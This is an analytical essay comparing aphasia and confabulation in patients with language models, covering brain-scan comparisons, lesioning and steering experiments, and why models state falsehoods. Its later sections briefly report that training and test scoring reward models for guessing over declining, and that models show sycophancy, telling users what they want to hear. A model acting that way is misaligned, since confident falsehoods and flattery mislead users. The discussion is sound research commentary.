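Patients with fluent aphasia have more behind their words than their speech suggests, which is the opposite of what people who compare them to chatbots want to show about chatbots. The bystander who calls the police and the doctor who writes "confused" both underestimate the patient because the speech is so disordered. Wernicke's aphasia is a language disorder in someone who is still an agent, even if some kinds of problem-solving have suffered too. The wrong words do not serve a rival set of aims, so the patient's agency has not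 split. Patients know that they are speaking but may be badly wrong about what they have said, so their self-attribution is only partly impaired.

So fluent aphasia doesn't support the weak claim, which requires fluent speech without a controlling agent. Global aphasia doesn't support it either, because patients with it can't speak fluently. Both conditions show that people can lose much of their language and keep their aims. They don't show whether a system that learned everything from text would separate language from aims in the same way. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the split between language and logic is inevitable or an accident of evolution, and suggest using neural networks to find out.

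## Aphasia tests and artificial lesions applied to language models

A chatbot and a person with Wernicke's aphasia usually make different kinds of mistakes, but they might still process language similarly internally. The study behind the University of Tokyo press release compared brain scans with the internal activity of four language models to look for such a similarity. Other researchers have deliberately damaged models to see whether the models then make the same mistakes as patients.

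### Comparing brain scans with model activity

Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, analysed existing scans of 234 people who had aphasia after a stroke. Of these, 130 had Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and often ungrammatical, and 52 had anomic aphasia, in which the main problem is finding words. The researchers classed these two groups as expressive and two others as receptive: 46 people with conduction aphasia, who mainly have trouble repeating what they hear, and six with Wernicke's aphasia. The controls were 15 people who had had a stroke without aphasia and 63 who had never had a stroke. No one did a task during the scan.

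The researchers used energy landscape analysis, which describes how a system moves among its usual patterns of activity. They divided the cortex into nine networks, such as the visual and auditory networks, and marked each one at each moment as active (+1) or inactive (−1). This gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. They then fitted a formula that assigns an energy to each pattern *V*:

*E*(*V*) = −Σᵢ *h*ᵢσᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

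Here σᵢ is the state of network *i*, *h*ᵢ is how strongly that network tends to be active, and *J*ᵢⱼ is how strongly networks *i* and *j* tend to be in the same state. The probability of a pattern is proportional to *e* to the power −*E*, so more common patterns have lower energy. A pattern is a local minimum of the energy landscape if switching any single network would raise the energy.

Next, the researchers simulated a ball moving across this landscape for 100,000 steps, with at most one network switching at each step. The ball always made a proposed downhill move. It could also move uphill, though less often the steeper the move, so it sometimes climbed out of a hollow. The researchers recorded how long it stayed in each hollow (dwelling time) and how often it went from one hollow to another (transition frequency).

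Finally, they measured how uneven these numbers were with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 if all the values are equal and approaches 1 if a few values make up nearly all of the total. People with expressive aphasia had more even dwelling times than the stroke patients without aphasia. People with receptive aphasia had more uneven transition frequencies than the controls, and the more uneven they were, the worse the person's comprehension tended to be (a correlation of −0.53).

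The four models were Google's ALBERT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama-3.1 and LLM-jp-3, a Japanese relative of Llama. The researchers grouped each model's internal units into nine clusters, each containing units with similar activity, then ran the same analysis. All four models had high Gini coefficients for both measures, significantly higher than those of the controls and the people with expressive aphasia, but not clearly different from those of the people with receptive aphasia. On a chart of the two coefficients, the models' points lay near those of the six people with Wernicke's aphasia. Watanabe and colleagues concluded that the models and people with receptive aphasia process information in similar ways.

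### How strong is the resemblance?

The evidence for this conclusion is weak, partly because failing to find a difference is not evidence that two groups are alike. The paper's example compares dwelling times for GPT-2 and patients with Wernicke's aphasia, and finds no significant difference (*t* = 1.5). If each of GPT-2's runs on 200 texts counted as one observation, that *t* value would correspond to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is not small. With only six patients, even a gap of 0.8 standard deviations would barely have reached significance. To show that the groups are similar, the researchers would have to say in advance how large a difference could be and still be negligible, then show that the real one is probably smaller.

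The "receptive" label is also misleading, because 46 of the 52 people in that group had conduction aphasia. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, people with conduction aphasia understand language relatively well. Most of the group therefore lacked the poor comprehension that made the comparison with chatbots appealing.

The models may also have appeared near these patients on the chart simply because their activity was very uneven. The models had deeper hollows than any of the human groups, and the receptive patients had the most uneven transition frequencies among the humans. Any system with sufficiently uneven activity might appear in the same area. Researchers have used this method on many kinds of data, including the activity of gut microbes in rodents. Watanabe and colleagues do not report testing an untrained network or one unrelated to language,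 so we can't tell whether the result reflects language at all.

The models' activity was not much like that of a brain at rest, either. ALBERT, which does not write text, normally applies the same layer 24 times, but the researchers applied it 200,000 times and analysed a stretch in the middle. They gave the other three models the first 20 tokens of randomly chosen texts and had them continue for thousands of tokens, or about a thousand for GPT-2. They did not ask the models questions or check whether uneven activity went with wrong answers. The models were also small, from 18 million parameters in ALBERT to 13 billion in LLM-jp-3. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

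Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that their samples and models were small. They also say that models' false statements may have different causes from the symptoms of receptive aphasia, and that people with Wernicke's aphasia speak less coherently than language models write. Their study is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show that chatbots have something like Wernicke's aphasia.

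### An aphasia test for text

A more direct approach is to give a model an aphasia test. Ordinary clinical tests don't work well on language models because they ask people to name pictures, make gestures or repeat spoken words, and some ask patients how they see their own condition. In *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) worked with speech therapists to adapt a clinical test for systems that only read and write.

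The test has four parts with five items each. The model has to choose a word ("Which one is an animal with a mane?"), answer yes-or-no questions ("Do you cut the grass with an axe?"), copy words and sentences exactly, and write a few sentences on topics such as a first job. A scorer checks the longer answers for 19 features of aphasia, including invented words, missing grammatical words and empty speech.

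Experts often disagree about these features. On 82 texts that more than one therapist rated, the therapists' agreement with each other was 0.286, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic scorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with their majority view at 0.255. The scorer therefore agrees with the therapists about as well as they agree with each other, but both levels of agreement are low, so the results for any single feature need caution.

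The names of the features also imply a speaker with something to say. A person has a word-finding problem if they want to say "kettle" and can't find the word. A model asked about its first job has never had one, so it is unclear what it would be failing to say. Roll and colleagues describe the patterns in models as "analogous, but not homologous" to human syndromes, meaning that they look alike but have different origins.

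### Removing parts of a model until it sounds aphasic

Lesioning a model means disabling chosen parts of it to see which abilities fail. *Language Impairment as a Lens* disabled attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on as it processes a text. The aim was to make models retell Cinderella, or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, as a person with aphasia would.

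They first trained a classifier on transcripts of people doing these two tasks. It sorts text into five classes: healthy speech, conduction or anomic aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and "model scrambles", meaning the loops and stray symbols that a broken model produces but a patient does not. It correctly classified 83.3 per cent of the transcripts left out of its training, but only 38 per cent of those with Wernicke's aphasia. Most of these test transcripts came from people whose other recordings were in the training data, so the classifier would probably do worse with new speakers.

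The search for a lesion then had three steps:

1. Disable each head by itself and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier assigns the resulting text to the target type of aphasia.
2. Disable heads together, starting from the top of the ranking, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to keep the probability above 0.5.

The researchers tested this method in 42 settings, combining seven models, two tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). It worked in 38, and in the other four the model produced scrambled text. The best method that did not use the classifier to guide its search worked in only ten. In one case, disabling 101 attention heads turned a fluent Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

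The researchers used the same classifier to guide the search and to test whether it had succeeded, which is somewhat circular. They therefore asked human experts to label the damaged models' answers, and the experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of them, so it is unlikely that the method was merely exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

The lesions did not separate the types of aphasia well. For the same model and task, the Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions typically shared 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. If removing a head made the text more Broca-like, it usually made the text more Wernicke-like too. In people, these two types of aphasia tend to come from damage to different parts of the brain.

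The type of aphasia also did not carry over to other topics. The researchers gave the models with Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions the other story task and the writing prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery. The classifier found the intended type in only one of 184 answers, though the models still wrote worse than they had before the lesions. A person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic. If the lesion had removed a general ability such as grammar, the damage should have taken the same form across topics.

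The researchers had more success with steering, which changes a model's internal activity but not its weights. They gave a model transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, and calculated the average difference in its activity between the two groups. Adding this difference while the model wrote made its text more like the patients' speech. On prompts not used to choose the settings, the classifier labelled 67 of 153 answers as the intended type. But the differences for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median similarity between 0.79 and 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions).

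These experiments show that pushing a model's activity in the right direction can make it imitate aphasia. This is not very surprising, since the direction came from patients' own transcripts. Removing the corresponding direction to reverse the lesions stopped the aphasia-like text in 53 of 54 cases, but in 52 of those the model produced scrambled text instead of healthy speech. Removing random directions stopped the aphasia-like text almost as often.

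### Do damaged models fail in the same way as patients?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a close resemblance between damaged language models and people with aphasia in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They trained models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, identified the components that contributed most to learning each type, and then damaged those components in the original models. On a text version of a standard clinical test, this produced more systematic, aphasia-like declines than damaging the same number of random components. However, their main measure was a total severity score, which can show that a model's language got worse without showing that it got worse in the same way as a particular group of patients' language.

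Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared individual symptoms of aphasia in language models and people. In each of five models with about a billion parameters, they set some or all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. They then used the Text Aphasia Battery to score 112,426 model outputs and 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia. Meaning was unclear in 45.2 per cent of the human samples and 14.4 per cent of the model outputs. Word-finding problems appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human samples but only 0.3 per cent of the model outputs. The models got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4 per cent of outputs, compared with 10.9 per cent of the human samples.

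The symptoms also combined differently in patients and damaged models. In a smaller set of texts that speech therapists had rated by hand, 50 of 306 samples from patients fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 samples from damaged models. Roll and colleagues concluded that the patterns seen in patients depend on how people learn and process language, and are not a general result of damage to any language system.

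Their averages have an important weakness, which appears when they compare stories and other longer answers with those of undamaged models:

| Type of symptom | Human narratives | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word sounds | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases, going off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

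The figures are average rates for the symptoms of each type. The damaged models hardly differ from the intact ones, because many of the lesions did very little. Damage to roughly the last 30 per cent of a model's layers had almost no effect. The averages therefore reflect how small models normally write as much as how damage changes their writing.

Much of the repetition also comes from the decoding policy. In the main experiment, the program always chose the most likely next token, which tends to produce loops. With random sampling and a repetition penalty, the loops disappeared from the outputs the researchers checked, which came from one model with one kind of damage. A symptom that depends on the decoding policy is poor evidence about the model's language abilities.

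Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, reached a more favourable conclusion. As in the earlier picture-naming study, they added random noise to a model's weights, but they compared the results with each of 278 patients. The model was LLaVA 1.6, which can take images as input. They varied which layer they damaged, how much of it, and how strongly, and tried each of the 4,000 combinations with 50 random draws.

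For each patient, the researchers looked for a damaged model that gave similar numbers of seven kinds of response, such as correct names, words with related meanings, invented words and no answer. They counted two numbers as similar if the difference was within the range by which a person's scores vary when they take the test twice. They found a match on at least six of the seven kinds for 97.8 per cent of patients, and on all seven for 79.5 per cent.

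With 200,000 damaged versions to choose from, some matches would occur by chance. When the researchers judged each combination by its typical result across the random draws, the share of patients with a match on at least six kinds of response fell to 55.8 per cent. They also drew five combinations at a time and found such a match for 34.9 per cent of patients. Artificial profiles, which kept the model's range of scores for each kind of response but mixed them independently, matched 25.8 per cent. The model's mistakes therefore combine somewhat as patients' mistakes do, but the advantage over chance is much smaller than one would assume from the headline figure.

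As in the earlier study, the model's sound-related errors did not match the patients' well. Patients who mainly replaced words with similar-sounding real words did so in about 38 per cent of their responses. In the model, such errors averaged no more than 8.4 per cent, even in the most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues found that it tended to produce non-words instead.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Roll and colleagues asked whether damaged models generally fail like patients, using free text and a long list of symptoms. Yang and colleagues asked whether at least one damaged model could match each patient's scores on a single test. Most damaged models could be unlike patients even if a large search finds a match for nearly every patient. Yang and colleagues also warn that similar outputs do not show that similar mechanisms produced them. The evidence so far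 shows that damage can make a model produce many of the same errors as patients, but it gives little reason to think the errors have the same causes.

### What this means for undamaged models

In all these experiments, the researchers had to change a model to make it sound aphasic. Before they added noise, LLaVA named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly, while the patients averaged about 83. In *Language Impairment as a Lens*, an automatic judge typically found none of the 19 aphasia features in the intact models' longer answers, and 2.7 per answer after the lesions. Larger models also seem harder to disrupt. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they disabled a component in a single layer of a model with seven billion parameters, and had to damage several layers at once to produce any.

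This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary language models are aphasic in the sense clinicians use. If a model already had Wernicke's aphasia, making it talk like a patient would not require a search through hundreds of attention heads. The intact small models sometimes repeated themselves or went off topic, but these faults are not enough to diagnose aphasia, and they depend partly on how the program chooses words.

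Watanabe and colleagues could reply that their claim concerns internal activity, which might resemble a patient's even if the text does not. Lesioning could test this. If uneven activity is a sign of receptive aphasia, it should increase more when damage makes a model write like someone with Wernicke's aphasia than when damage makes it write like someone with Broca's. None of these studies tested this prediction.

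These studies also do not show whether a model has aims. Even a perfect match with Wernicke's aphasia would not be evidence that a model lacks aims, because people with that condition keep theirs. To test for aims, researchers would need to damage a model's language and see whether it could still pursue a goal, much as S.A. could still solve subtraction problems after losing most of his grammar.

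This is difficult with a system that does everything through text. The lesions in *Language Impairment as a Lens* also reduced the probability that models gave to the correct answers on a test of general knowledge, typically by a factor of about 2.4. But the models had to answer with a letter from A to D, so this probability would also fall if damage made them less likely to produce any of the four letters. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the drop came from lost knowledge and how much from the models becoming worse at giving an answer.

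## Confabulation: false memories in patients and false statements by models

The mistakes of people who confabulate resemble a chatbot's much more than the mistakes of people with aphasia do. People who confabulate understand questions and speak in normal sentences with ordinary words, but they sincerely report things that never happened. One such patient, Henry, said his four children were adopted. Writers on AI often call a model's false statements confabulations too, usually meaning that both patient and model fill gaps in their knowledge with something plausible. But gap-filling is only one theory of why patients confabulate, and many patients do not fit it.

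### Four forms of confabulation

Clinicians use the word "confabulation" for several conditions that can occur separately. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues tested 29 people with amnesia (severe memory loss) after brain injuries and looked for four forms of confabulation.

An intrusion is a wrong word that someone gives when recalling a list. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 42-year-old woman who produced 37 intrusions, mostly items from other tests, including some tests she had taken days before. She knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation.

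A momentary confabulation is a false memory that someone reports in conversation, usually in answer to a question. A 53-year-old woman in the same study would make up a story about why the hospital had to be in a different city. When asked about her plans for the day, she listed unrealistic activities, but she never tried to carry them out.

Fantastic confabulations are stories that could hardly be true. Nahum and colleagues had only one patient with this form, a 34-year-old man who said that a helicopter had landed in his garden the day before and that armed soldiers had tried to kill him because he was a spy. He spent most of his time in his room, often in bed.

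In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, people act on their false memories and are disoriented, so they may not know the date, where they are or why they are there. One 58-year-old woman, whose children were all adults, packed her suitcase in the morning and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Ten of the 29 patients had this form.

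Two of those ten produced one intrusion or none, while several other patients produced many intrusions but never acted on a false memory. Because of this double dissociation, a theory that correctly explains one form of confabulation may be wrong about another.

### A psychiatrist with no patients to see

The best-known example of someone acting on a false memory is a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, burst near the front of her brain. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) reports that she believed she was working at the clinic and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. *Get real* (Liverani, Freitas and colleagues, 2020) reports that she also repeatedly tried to leave the hospital to meet them.

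She had once been a psychiatrist with patients to see, and leaving the room would have been sensible if patients were waiting. But she mistook a memory of her working life for her present situation.

Other patients make the same kind of mistake. A young lawyer with an inflamed brain searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. C went into hospital in the early 2000s, but he thought it was 1976, that he was 42 and that Richard Nixon was President. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had actually held that job about 30 years earlier.

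Schnider explains these cases as a failure of reality filtering. When a memory comes to mind, the healthy brain checks whether it applies to the present and produces a signal if it does not. Schnider attributes this signal to the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. Without the signal, any memory can seem to be about the present. In healthy people, brain recordings show the signal after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person has recognised what the memory is about.

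### How researchers test reality filtering

Schnider and colleagues devised a task with two runs. In the first, the person sees 120 drawings one at a time and says whether each has already appeared. Eighty are first appearances and 40 are repeats. The person can do this by familiarity alone, since only the repeats should look familiar.

About an hour later, the person sees the same drawings in a different order, with different ones repeated, and is told to forget the first run and report only repeats within the second. Every drawing is now familiar, so the person has to tell whether it has already appeared in this run or only in the previous one.

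The score measures how much worse the false alarms get:

*confusion* = *F*₂/*H*₂ − *F*₁/*H*₁

Here *H* is the number of repeats the person correctly recognises in a run, and *F* is the number of first appearances they wrongly report as repeats. For example, someone who recognises 36 repeats in each run, but whose *F* rises from 4 to 25, scores 25/36 − 4/36, or about 0.58.

Five patients who acted on their confabulations took this test, and all five scored higher than every other patient and healthy control. In the later study by Nahum and colleagues, such patients averaged 0.52, compared with 0.18 for other people with amnesia. The task is easy for most people. Liverani, Freitas and colleagues found that, in a version for children, healthy 10- to 13-year-olds correctly judged about 94 per cent of first appearances in the second run.

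Nahum and colleagues also tested whether patients learn when an expected event fails to happen. The patients predicted which of two faces would have a black disc on its nose. The disc stayed with one face for several turns, then moved to the other. After the disc failed to appear where they expected it, the patients who acted on their confabulations chose the same face again 74 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for other patients. Schnider sees the same failure in the psychiatrist, who never found any patients waiting for her but kept expecting them.

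Nahum and colleagues correctly classified 93 per cent of their patients as acting on confabulations or not, using the disc errors and a test of delayed recall. They chose these measures using the same small group, so the accuracy would probably be lower with new patients. Patients' scores on the two-run task returned to normal as they stopped confabulating, which is stronger evidence.

### Rival explanations

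Another theory is that patients fail to monitor what they retrieve. A wrong memory comes to mind, and deliberate checking fails to reject it. In support, Nahum and colleagues cite studies in which confabulating patients gave more wrong details when they retold fairy tales and Bible stories. Confusion about the present does not obviously explain such errors, since these stories are not about present events. The evidence is weaker for a version of the theory on which patients cannot tell where their memories came from, because one confabulating patient did no worse on tests of this than patients who did not confabulate.

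Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, argue that confabulation is a disturbance in a person's sense of their own past, present and future. Patients mistake things they have done many times for single events. Asked what they did yesterday, they may say they went to work, because they did so for years. Unlike other patients with amnesia, confabulating patients in one experiment tended to judge items they had studied four times as ones they had seen only once. This explains why most confabulations sound ordinary. One 67-year-old woman told her doctor that her illness began with a sore throat that kept her off school, which a doctor who did not know her age could easily have believed.

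Habits do not explain every case. A patient called MG, waiting for a brain scan, told a radiologist that he had just brought a friend to the neurology department. There was no such friend, and nothing suggests that MG had ever made such a visit. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits the situation, the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, supplies the most plausible explanation. That could be right, but then these cases involve something like gap-filling after all.

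They also object that 200 to 300 milliseconds is too short to verify a memory such as having eaten at a restaurant last night, but this overlooks the part of Schnider's theory that places the filter before the person recognises the memory's content. Their other, stronger objection is that the two-run task uses pictures that patients saw up to an hour earlier, while patients confabulate about jobs they left decades ago, and the brain may handle the two kinds of memory differently.

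A fourth theory is that patients confabulate because they want their situation to be better than it is. This might explain why a psychiatrist who is now a patient would believe he was still treating patients. However, one of the patients Nahum and colleagues studied believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were alive and regularly visited him. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave 19 healthy people the two-run task with pleasant and neutral pictures. The brain signal associated with filtering was equally strong for both. This is some evidence that pleasant memories are no harder to filter out, but looking at a pleasant picture is very different from wanting one's old life back.

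Reality filtering has the best experimental support as an explanation of why some patients act on false memories, though much of that support comes from Schnider's own group. It is much less clear whether reality filtering explains false statements that patients do not act on.

### Do patients fill gaps in memory?

The original gap-filling theory, now more than a century old, was that patients who cannot remember something make up an answer to avoid embarrassment. One way to test it is to ask questions that nobody could be expected to answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" Someone who filled every gap would make up an answer. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients who confabulate about other things generally say they do not know, as healthy people do. Nahum and colleagues found so few invented answers to such questions that they did not analyse them separately.

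Schnider and colleagues also asked about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" The table gives the average number of answers patients made up, along with Kopelman's results for questions about forgettable days and events.

| Study | Questions | Patients who acted on or volunteered confabulations | Other patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
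| Schnider and colleagues | 15 on things that do not exist | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Nahum and colleagues | 15 on things that do not exist | 1.0 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Kopelman | Personal events nobody would recall | 5 and 7.5 (two patients) | 0 and 5 (two patients) | 2.0 |

The differences in the first two studies were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against gap-filling. Only five patients who acted on their confabulations took Schnider's test. Two of them answered more fake questions than any healthy person did, and two answered none. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

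Kopelman's two patients made up more answers than healthy people, but so did a patient with frontal damage who was not a confabulator. A patient can also answer such a question without inventing anything. C's claim about working as an aircraft technician, for example, was a real memory from the wrong decade.

The best evidence for gap-filling concerns momentary confabulation. Nahum and colleagues found that patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers on a general confabulation questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. But this result depends heavily on the man with the spy stories, who scored highest on both measures. Recalculating from the paper's individual scores gives a correlation of about 0.30 for the other 14 patients.

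The fake questions may also be the wrong test. Most people would be embarrassed to admit that they don't know what they did yesterday, but not that they don't know where Premont is. A patient might therefore make up answers only to questions that a healthy person could answer. The evidence counts against the idea that patients make things up whenever memory fails, but some patients may still do so selectively.

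For many patients, especially those who act on their false memories, confabulation is better described as failing to notice that a real memory is out of date than as filling a gap. Comparisons with chatbots usually assume gap-filling. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, for instance, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) define confabulations as false memories that fill gaps, and compare them with the plausible answers a model gives when it lacks information.

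### Why models state falsehoods

A language model can produce a false statement even if nothing went wrong in pretraining. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites an argument by Kalai and Vempala that such errors follow from calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a model has to continue "She was born on" for a person whose birthday did not appear in its training text. Biographies nearly always give a date there, so a model that predicts text well will probably produce one. If it gives every day of the year the same probability, the date it produces will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

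Further training can teach a model to say that it does not know, but it can also discourage this. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links invented answers to training that rewards fluent answers over declining to answer. Test scoring can have the same effect. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only raise the score. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, a guess raises the average score only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

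Figures that OpenAI published in 2025 show how much a model's error rate can depend on its willingness to decline questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The second model gave almost as many right answers as the first, but only about a third as many wrong ones. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and not current error rates.

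*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes part of the mechanism behind false statements in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper studies features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. One set of features makes the model decline to answer and is active by default. A second set responds to familiar names and suppresses the first. The model says basketball when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers artificially activated the second set, the model said that Batkin played chess.

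The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the features for declining to answer, although the model could not retrieve a correct title.

This is closer to the two-run task than to gap-filling. The patients in that task accept a drawing because it is familiar, when familiarity is no longer a good guide, and the model answers a question about Karpathy because his name is familiar. But the patient did see the drawing in an earlier run, whereas Karpathy never wrote the paper. A model that names a former president as the current one, because its training text ended before an election, is more like C with his answers from the 1970s. But C had lived through the years he left out, whereas the model's training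 text did not cover the period after the election.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and other models may work differently. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared normal and faulty answers in several small open models in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They report that false statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) involve different internal disruptions. This suggests that a single clinical term is unlikely to cover everything that makes a model's answer untrue.

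### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"?

People usually call a model's false statement a "hallucination". But a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room, and a language model that gets a date wrong has not misperceived anything. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" because it describes an incorrect account that draws on existing knowledge and context, and because they think it does not imply consciousness. They accept that people understand "hallucination" and that it captures the way a model creates something new, and they consider "confabulation" less familiar and less vivid.

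Their case against "hallucination" is stronger than their case for "confabulation". A confabulating patient has memories and believes the false ones, so "confabulation" also implies a good deal about the speaker's mind.

De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for text, though they think "hallucination" better suits speech-recognition programs, which can turn noise or silence into words that nobody spoke. They report that serious transcription errors range from about 1 per cent in controlled conditions to 80 per cent in some real-world uses. They limit the comparison with patients to observable behaviour and say the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. They also exclude errors that a model repeats from its training text, which they attribute to misinformation.

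This is a sensible limit, but patients and models also behave differently. Some patients act on their false memories by walking out of therapy, packing suitcases or looking for court files. Many also say "I don't know" to the kind of question that o4-mini nearly always tried to answer.

*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) goes much further and calls the parallel between Korsakoff patients and language models "not metaphorical" but formal. It lists gap-filling as the mechanism in patients and damage to the hippocampus as the root cause. The claim about the hippocampus is wrong about most patients. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that people confabulate only if at least part of the hippocampus survives, and that those who lose it on both sides have amnesia but don't confabulate. Schnider disagrees that confabulation requires a surviving hippocampus, but he also finds that patients who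 confabulate often have no hippocampal damage.

The paper also claims that neither system can check itself and that both need someone outside to correct them. Patients can improve, though. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) gave ten patients nine sessions over three weeks, in which they learned some material, recalled it and found out which answers were wrong. Their confabulations decreased, and relatives noticed the change in everyday life. Ten other patients, who spent three weeks on a waiting list, did not improve.

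AI researchers who use the word "confabulation" disagree about what it means. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, it means a wrong answer that changes for irrelevant reasons. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets may name the right variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for a wrong answer that persists no matter what one changes when running the model, so no error fits both definitions. The term "false statement" avoids this confusion and does not suggest a diagnosis.

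### Is a language model like a left hemisphere on its own?

Smith and colleagues note that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves the left to dominate in a more literal and overconfident way. They think a language model resembles this unchecked left hemisphere, and that a doctor who reviews its answers supplies what the right hemisphere would have contributed. De Boer and colleagues repeat the comparison.

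Some evidence links confabulation with the right hemisphere. All the patients Triviño and colleagues treated had damage there or in the frontal lobes, apart from a few whose damage was diffuse. But the researchers point out that similar damage on the left often causes severe language problems, and people who cannot speak well are unlikely to be included in a study of confabulation. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two of the patients who acted on their confabulations had damage only on the left, in and around the orbitofrontal cortex. Confabulation in such patients seems to depend on whether the damage affects that region or its connections, not on which hemisphere it is in.

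A doctor who checks a model's answers can catch a wrong dose because they know the right one or can look it up. This check would be just as useful if confabulation had nothing to do with the right hemisphere.

### What confabulating patients are trying to do

The psychiatrist was pursuing a goal. She wanted to see her patients and took steps that would have got her to them if they had existed. Another patient, who wanted to go deer hunting with friends that afternoon, went to a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange it. Such patients have goals, but the disc task suggests that they pursue them less well because they are bad at giving up a plan when events contradict it.

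Her words and actions also served the same aim, so she passes the test for unity of agency. The 53-year-old woman who described plans she never acted on is a harder case. Schnider and colleagues could not tell whether she believed what she said. Her talk seems to have had little influence on what she did, so she may be an example of fluent speech without a controlling agent. But she may simply have wanted to give the examiner an answer, as people often do.

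The psychiatrist knew that she was the one leaving the room, and she could say why. Her reason was based on a false belief, but it probably did make her leave, unlike the reasons people invent for actions whose real cause they do not know. She misjudged the status of her memory. Schnider reports that some patients later remember living through events they have only talked about.

A single false answer from a model tells us little about whether it passes any of the three tests. The statement that Batkin plays chess gives no sign of an aim beyond answering the question. A closer counterpart to the psychiatrist would be a model with tools and stored notes that acts on information it should have discarded. Suppose a model that orders goods for a shop has a note that a customer is waiting for a delivery, although the customer cancelled last week. If the model tries to order the goods, finds them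 out of stock and tries another supplier, it is working towards a result that nobody wants any more. The switch to another supplier is evidence of goal pursuit even though the note is wrong.

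## Split-brain patients: one agent or two

Unlike the confabulating psychiatrist, split-brain patients can act in ways that contradict what they say. A patient may say he saw nothing while his left hand draws something related to what appeared on the screen. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether such a patient is one agent or two.

### The operation and the crossed wiring

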